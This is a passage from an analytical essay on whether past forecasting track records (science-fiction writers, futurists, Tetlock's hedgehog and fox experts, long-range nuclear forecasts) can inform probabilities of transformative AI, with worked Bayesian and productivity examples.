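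That is a stronger defence than Toffler's appeal to old maps, because the scenarios contain enough dates and numbers for readers to find the mistakes. The defence justifies writing scenarios, but it doesn't make any particular ending more likely. In 2021 Kokotajlo also challenged anyone who held his errors against him to produce an equally detailed and more accurate scenario from that year. Asking for such a baseline is fair when comparing scenarios. But a critic who doubted only the propaganda story in 2021 was right about it, even without writing a scenario for the next five years.

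## What a track record can show about transformative AI

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Nobody has a track record of forecasting changes that large, since the last one began more than two hundred years ago. Anyone judging claims about transformative AI by past forecasts has to reason from forecasts of smaller things, such as videophones and nuclear tests.

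Tyler Cowen's challenge to look at how past thinkers did gives sceptics a way to doubt the argument for transformative AI without finding a flaw in it. They can reason that if thoughtful people have usually been wrong about the distant future, this argument is probably wrong too. Karnofsky adds that people often conclude they should set aside theories of the future and reduce suffering today.

The challenge is fair, but it applies to every confident forecast, including the forecast that AI will change little. In an informal post, *Futurism's Track Record*, Muehlhauser gave his impression that educated opinion has almost always greatly underestimated what would become technically feasible. He thought futurists had judged feasibility much better, but had set their dates too early and shown little ability to foresee social consequences. If he is right, futurists deserve more trust when they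 say that machines will match people at most work than when they describe the society that follows.

### Karnofsky's answer and Luu's reply

Karnofsky replies to Cowen that today's AI forecasts may be like Asimov's, with about half the hard ones right, or like Heinlein's, which were mostly worthless. He argues that even this much uncertainty is enough to take seriously the idea that this could be the most important century.

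Karnofsky also expects today's forecasts to be better than the science fiction writers'. As far as he can tell, the writers were guessing casually, with no probabilities and little reasoning. Open Philanthropy's staff spent thousands of hours on reports about AI, weighed counterarguments and trained themselves in calibration. He guesses that forecasts made with moderate effort are much better than those made with almost none, but the science fiction study can't test this because it covered only casual forecasts.

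Luu replies that the new forecasts use the old methods and add probabilities at the end. His main example is Open Philanthropy's "biological anchors" report. It uses comparisons with brains and evolution to estimate how much computing it would take to build transformative AI, then estimates when that much would be affordable. Karnofsky summarised the result as a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. Luu points out that the answer depends heavily on how much cheaper computing gets. The model gives a 34% chance of transformative AI if computing gets no cheaper after 2025, and 88% if computing is unlimited and free. The report's estimate of future computing prices came from someone who was not a chip specialist, and Luu considers it arbitrary.

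The method resembles Kurzweil's, and calibration training can't correct a poor estimate of chip prices. But Luu's figures weaken the precise dates much more than Karnofsky's modest claim. A 34% chance, assuming no progress in hardware, would still be high enough to take seriously. To reject the claim, a critic has to dispute the assumption that enough computing power would be enough to produce transformative AI, and Luu thinks 34% is too high without a stronger argument. He doesn't say that transformative AI is unlikely, and he would find a guess of 10%, 50% or 80% plausible but have no particular confidence in any of them.

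### What a record does to a probability

Karnofsky's comparison with Asimov carries a hit rate over from one kind of claim to another. An invented example shows when that works. Suppose a futurist foretells 40% of the developments that later occur and 20% of those that don't. She now foretells one more, to which an informed reader had given a 10% chance. By Bayes' theorem, the chance becomes

$$\frac{0.40 \times 0.10}{0.40 \times 0.10 \;+\; 0.20 \times 0.90} = \frac{0.04}{0.22} \approx 18\%$$

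She is twice as likely to predict something that will happen as something that won't, so her claim doubles the odds from 1:9 to 2:9. If the reader had started at 0.1%, her claim would raise the chance only to about 0.2%. Asimov was right roughly half the time, but that implies a 50% chance of transformative AI only if it was about as likely to begin with as the things he usually predicted, and a new industrial revolution is a much larger claim than a telephone with a screen.

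The ratio also depends on developments she never mentioned. The table compares her with a second futurist who made the same numbers of correct and incorrect predictions as she did.

| | First futurist | Second futurist |
|---|---|---|
| Foretold and occurred | 40 | 40 |
| Occurred but not foretold | 60 | 360 |
| Foretold but did not occur | 180 | 180 |
| Neither foretold nor occurred | 720 | 720 |
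| Hit rate | 18% | 18% |
| Share of occurring developments foretold | 40% | 10% |
| Share of other developments foretold | 20% | 20% |
| A 10% chance becomes | 18% | 5% |

Both futurists score 18% if only their predictions are graded. Yet a new prediction from the second should make a reader *less* confident that the development will happen, because he predicted twice as large a share of the developments that didn't happen as of those that did. His 360 omissions account for the whole difference between the two futurists. If the first futurist had left the new development off her list, that would also have been informative, lowering its chance from 10% to about 8%.

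Nobody has an agreed list from which to fill in the second and fourth rows for a real author. In the comments on *Futurism's Track Record*, one reader called the failure to foresee home computers and the web a serious mark against futurism. Another answered that Murray Leinster's 1946 story "A Logic Named Joe" has networked home computers and something like a search engine. A third objected that pulp magazines published so many stories that one of them would fit almost any invention. In terms of the formula, if stories cover nearly every possibility, they are about as likely to include things that won't happen as things that will, so finding an invention in one proves nothing.

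Agreement among several futurists is stronger evidence than one futurist's claim only if they reached their views separately. Three independent claims, each doubling the odds, would raise a probability of 10% to 47%. Three authors who have all read Kurzweil might add little to what Kurzweil said. Direct evidence can easily outweigh the futurists' claims. Someone who watches AI systems prove open theorems or fail at office work learns much more about AI than they could from Asimov's record.

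### Experts with one big idea

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) provides the best evidence on whether a forecaster's style of reasoning matters. For almost twenty years he collected forecasts from about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. According to *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book, a typical question had three possible answers, such as economic growth below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between, and the expert divided ten points among them. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), where Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner summarise the study, gives a total of about 28,000 predictions, while WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* gives more than 82,000. The larger number probably includes all three answers to each question.

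The average expert did slightly better than giving every answer an equal chance, and slightly worse than a rule that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat everyone. Years of experience and forecasting in one's own field made no difference, but the way experts thought did. Tetlock borrowed two terms from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, calling experts "hedgehogs" if they applied one big idea to everything and "foxes" if they combined many small ideas and doubted grand theories. Hedgehogs did worse than random guessing, while foxes did better than guessing and sometimes better than the more-of-the-same rule, though not by much.

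LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter summary of *Expert Political Judgment* reports that hedgehogs predicted too much change and were notably weak on longer-term forecasts in their own specialities. They also made bolder forecasts, but giving them any reasonable amount of extra credit for bold successes did not close the gap with foxes. When events proved them wrong, hedgehogs changed their minds by 19% of the amount that Bayes' theorem required, compared with 59% for foxes. When events proved them right, hedgehogs changed their minds by 80% of the required amount and foxes by 60%. Someone who learns mainly from successes will become more confident in a big idea almost regardless of how well it predicts events.

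Toffler and Kurzweil look like hedgehogs, but neither took Tetlock's test. Some of the hedgehogs Tetlock tested argued that they saw irreversible long-run trends and that the questions ended too soon to show it. A stage theorist could make the same defence, and the "long-term" results in Tetlock's 2005 book do mostly cover three to five years, as Muehlhauser found by asking him. But the hedgehogs believed in conflicting trends, so most of them had to be wrong.

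The hedgehogs' errors partly canceled out. According to *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes', and more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs. That is a reason to read several rival theorists instead of one, though a reader can average their probabilities only if they state them.

Foxes were especially prone to overestimating probabilities when they considered detailed scenarios. Tetlock asked experts how likely Canada was to break up, first as a simple question and then as a set of detailed scenarios about elections, referendums and the economy. The probabilities should have added up to 1 both times. With the scenarios, they added up to 1.58 on average and 2.09 among foxes. When the foxes then scaled their answers back to 1, they were no more accurate than hedgehogs. Open-minded readers of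 a detailed AI scenario may therefore be the most likely to overestimate the probability of every branch.

### Forecasts 25 years ahead

The much longer forecasts came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, analysed the answers of 13 people questioned in 1988 and 34 questioned in 1997. They estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about borders and secession. Over 25 years, 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions ended in change. The table gives average Brier scores over all three horizons. The last column is derived from how often change occurred.

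| | Specialists | Other participants | Always predicting no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | About 0.08 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 | About 0.15 |

Both groups did better than the no-change rule. For the 25-year horizon, the nuclear specialists gave Pakistan a 71% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons and North Korea 72%, while the other group put both close to 50%. The specialists also gave Iran a 52% chance, but Iran did not acquire them.

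*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a follow-up by the same team, measured how often a forecaster gave a higher probability to a case that ended in change than to one that didn't. Guessing would score 50%. On nuclear weapons, specialists scored 98% at five years and 97% at twenty-five, while other forecasters fell from 93% to 89%. On borders, scores fell from 86% to 75%. The team discusses an explanation from the political scientist Daniel Treisman, who thinks long-range forecasting works where causes are regular. A country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a bomb, and a specialist can check for them, whereas borders change for many different local reasons.

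These results rest on only 4 specialists in 1988, 11 in 1997, and three countries that openly became nuclear powers. Tetlock and colleagues say that they asked easy questions about a calm period. Still, the study shows that forecasting 25 years ahead is sometimes possible.

### From politics to technology

Treisman's idea applies fairly well to technology. The falling cost of solar panels or computing is regular in his sense, while the social effects of a new machine are less regular, like borders. This fits the records of Toffler and Kurzweil, and the finding that experts may be better at judging whether an invention will come than when.

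The finding that hedgehogs predict too much change applies less well to AI. In politics, governments and borders usually stay in place, so anyone who keeps predicting upheaval will be less accurate than a forecast of no change. But rapid change is normal in computing, and most of the recent forecasts of AI benchmarks that missed had expected too little progress, so the caution that helped Tetlock's foxes would have made their forecasts worse there. Ignoring one's own mistakes seems harmful in either field. Luu found this habit in nearly all the futurists he graded, and the opposite habit in the programmers and executives who did well.

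Whether to trust specialists is less clear. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) favours superforecasters over specialists on the danger of engineered pandemics, partly because superforecasters seem to do better in the scant evidence on long-run forecasting. The nuclear results favour specialists, as do the grades Kott and Perconti gave to military forecasts by well-informed authors, although nobody compared those authors with generalists on the same questions.

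Rare, enormous events are a further problem for judging track records, as Tetlock and colleagues illustrate with nuclear war. In 1997 the proliferation specialists put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years at 11% on average, and the other participants put it at 18%. No one did, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, they would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 on the Brier scale, where lower is better. A forecaster who mostly expects nothing to happen, as Brooks does, will have a good record right up until something does. This limits what a good record can show for people who doubt transformative AI, but it doesn't support people who predict it, since most predicted upheavals never come.

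### From a benchmark to an economy

A forecaster could predict AI benchmark scores exactly and still be wrong about when AI will change the economy. The economy won't change much until companies have gone through the slower stages of adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. American factories, for example, began buying electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but the large productivity gains came in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned the buildings and the flow of work. Even after companies adopt AI, the work it can't do may slow everything else.

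Suppose a product takes 100 hours of work, and AI cuts 50 of those hours to 5. The total falls to 55 hours, so output per hour rises by about 80%. Spread over twenty years, that would add about three percentage points to yearly growth, which is a lot for a rich country but well short of a new industrial revolution. Even if AI did its half instantly, output per hour would only double. With 90% of the hours automated, it could rise at most tenfold, and with 99%, a hundredfold. The example assumes that every product needs the same mix of work as before and that people move to the work that remains. Under those assumptions, automating the last few per cent of tasks matters more than automating the first fifty, and nobody has a good benchmark for those last tasks.

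Narrow forecasts don't show how widely AI will affect the economy. A forecast of a score on software tasks could be correct whether every industry booms or only software does.

Stage theories assume that a technical change will lead to a wider transformation. Toffler assumed that new methods of production would bring new kinds of family, company and government. Kurzweil extrapolated from the price of computing to the merger of people and machines. *AI 2027* instead argues for the link, claiming that automated AI research would soon produce systems able to do the remaining work as well.

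### The best case for each kind of reasoning

The best argument for thinking in stages comes from the history of growth. 80,000 Hours' *This could be the most important century*, an interview with Karnofsky, points out that for the first 99% of human history the world economy grew by less than 0.1% a year. Anyone extending that trend in 1700 would have missed the industrial revolution. At 2% a year, an economy becomes about 400 million times larger in a thousand years, so today's growth will probably have to slow down at some point, if it doesn't speed up or collapse first. Assuming that the coming centuries will resemble the last one is therefore also a strange forecast. This is a good reason to expect a change of era eventually, but it doesn't show when the change will come or whether an AI boom is more likely than a long slowdown.

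The economist John Cochrane defends big ideas differently in the Cato Unbound debate. He agrees that nobody can forecast next year's economy well, but says economists mostly ask what would happen if a government adopted a certain policy, and that a few firm principles answer such questions better than a mixture of many. In 1968 Milton Friedman used simple reasoning to predict that continued inflation would not keep unemployment down, and events in the 1970s supported his prediction. A stage theory of AI can take the same conditional form. If machines could do all the work that people do, including building more machines, the supply of workers would no longer limit growth. Someone could be right about that but very bad at predicting dates, and Tetlock's scores would mostly measure the accuracy of the dates.

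But Cochrane supports this with the examples of Friedman and Ronald Reagan, whom he picked because he thinks they were right, which is the kind of selection Cowen warned against. Hedgehogs with other principles made conditional forecasts too. In *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedgehogs* (2011), the economist Robin Hanson notes that colleagues and funders had long approved of hedgehogs, and that Tetlock's contribution was to check their claims against data. Nobody has yet checked conditional claims this way on that scale.

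Narrow forecasts are useful because forecasters find out when they are wrong. People who underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark in 2021 knew it within a year, and some of them did better the next time. Tetlock's simple rule of predicting more of the same beat the average expert, and hindcasts of cost trends come with a measured error. Narrow forecasts can also test a stage theory long before its era is due. If AI is going to transform the economy by 2040, then working hours, company spending and productivity should start to look unusual well before that, and someone who believes the theory can predict by how much. The weakness of narrow forecasts is that past data may give no sign of a coming change of era, a problem that a trend-follower in 1700 would have had.
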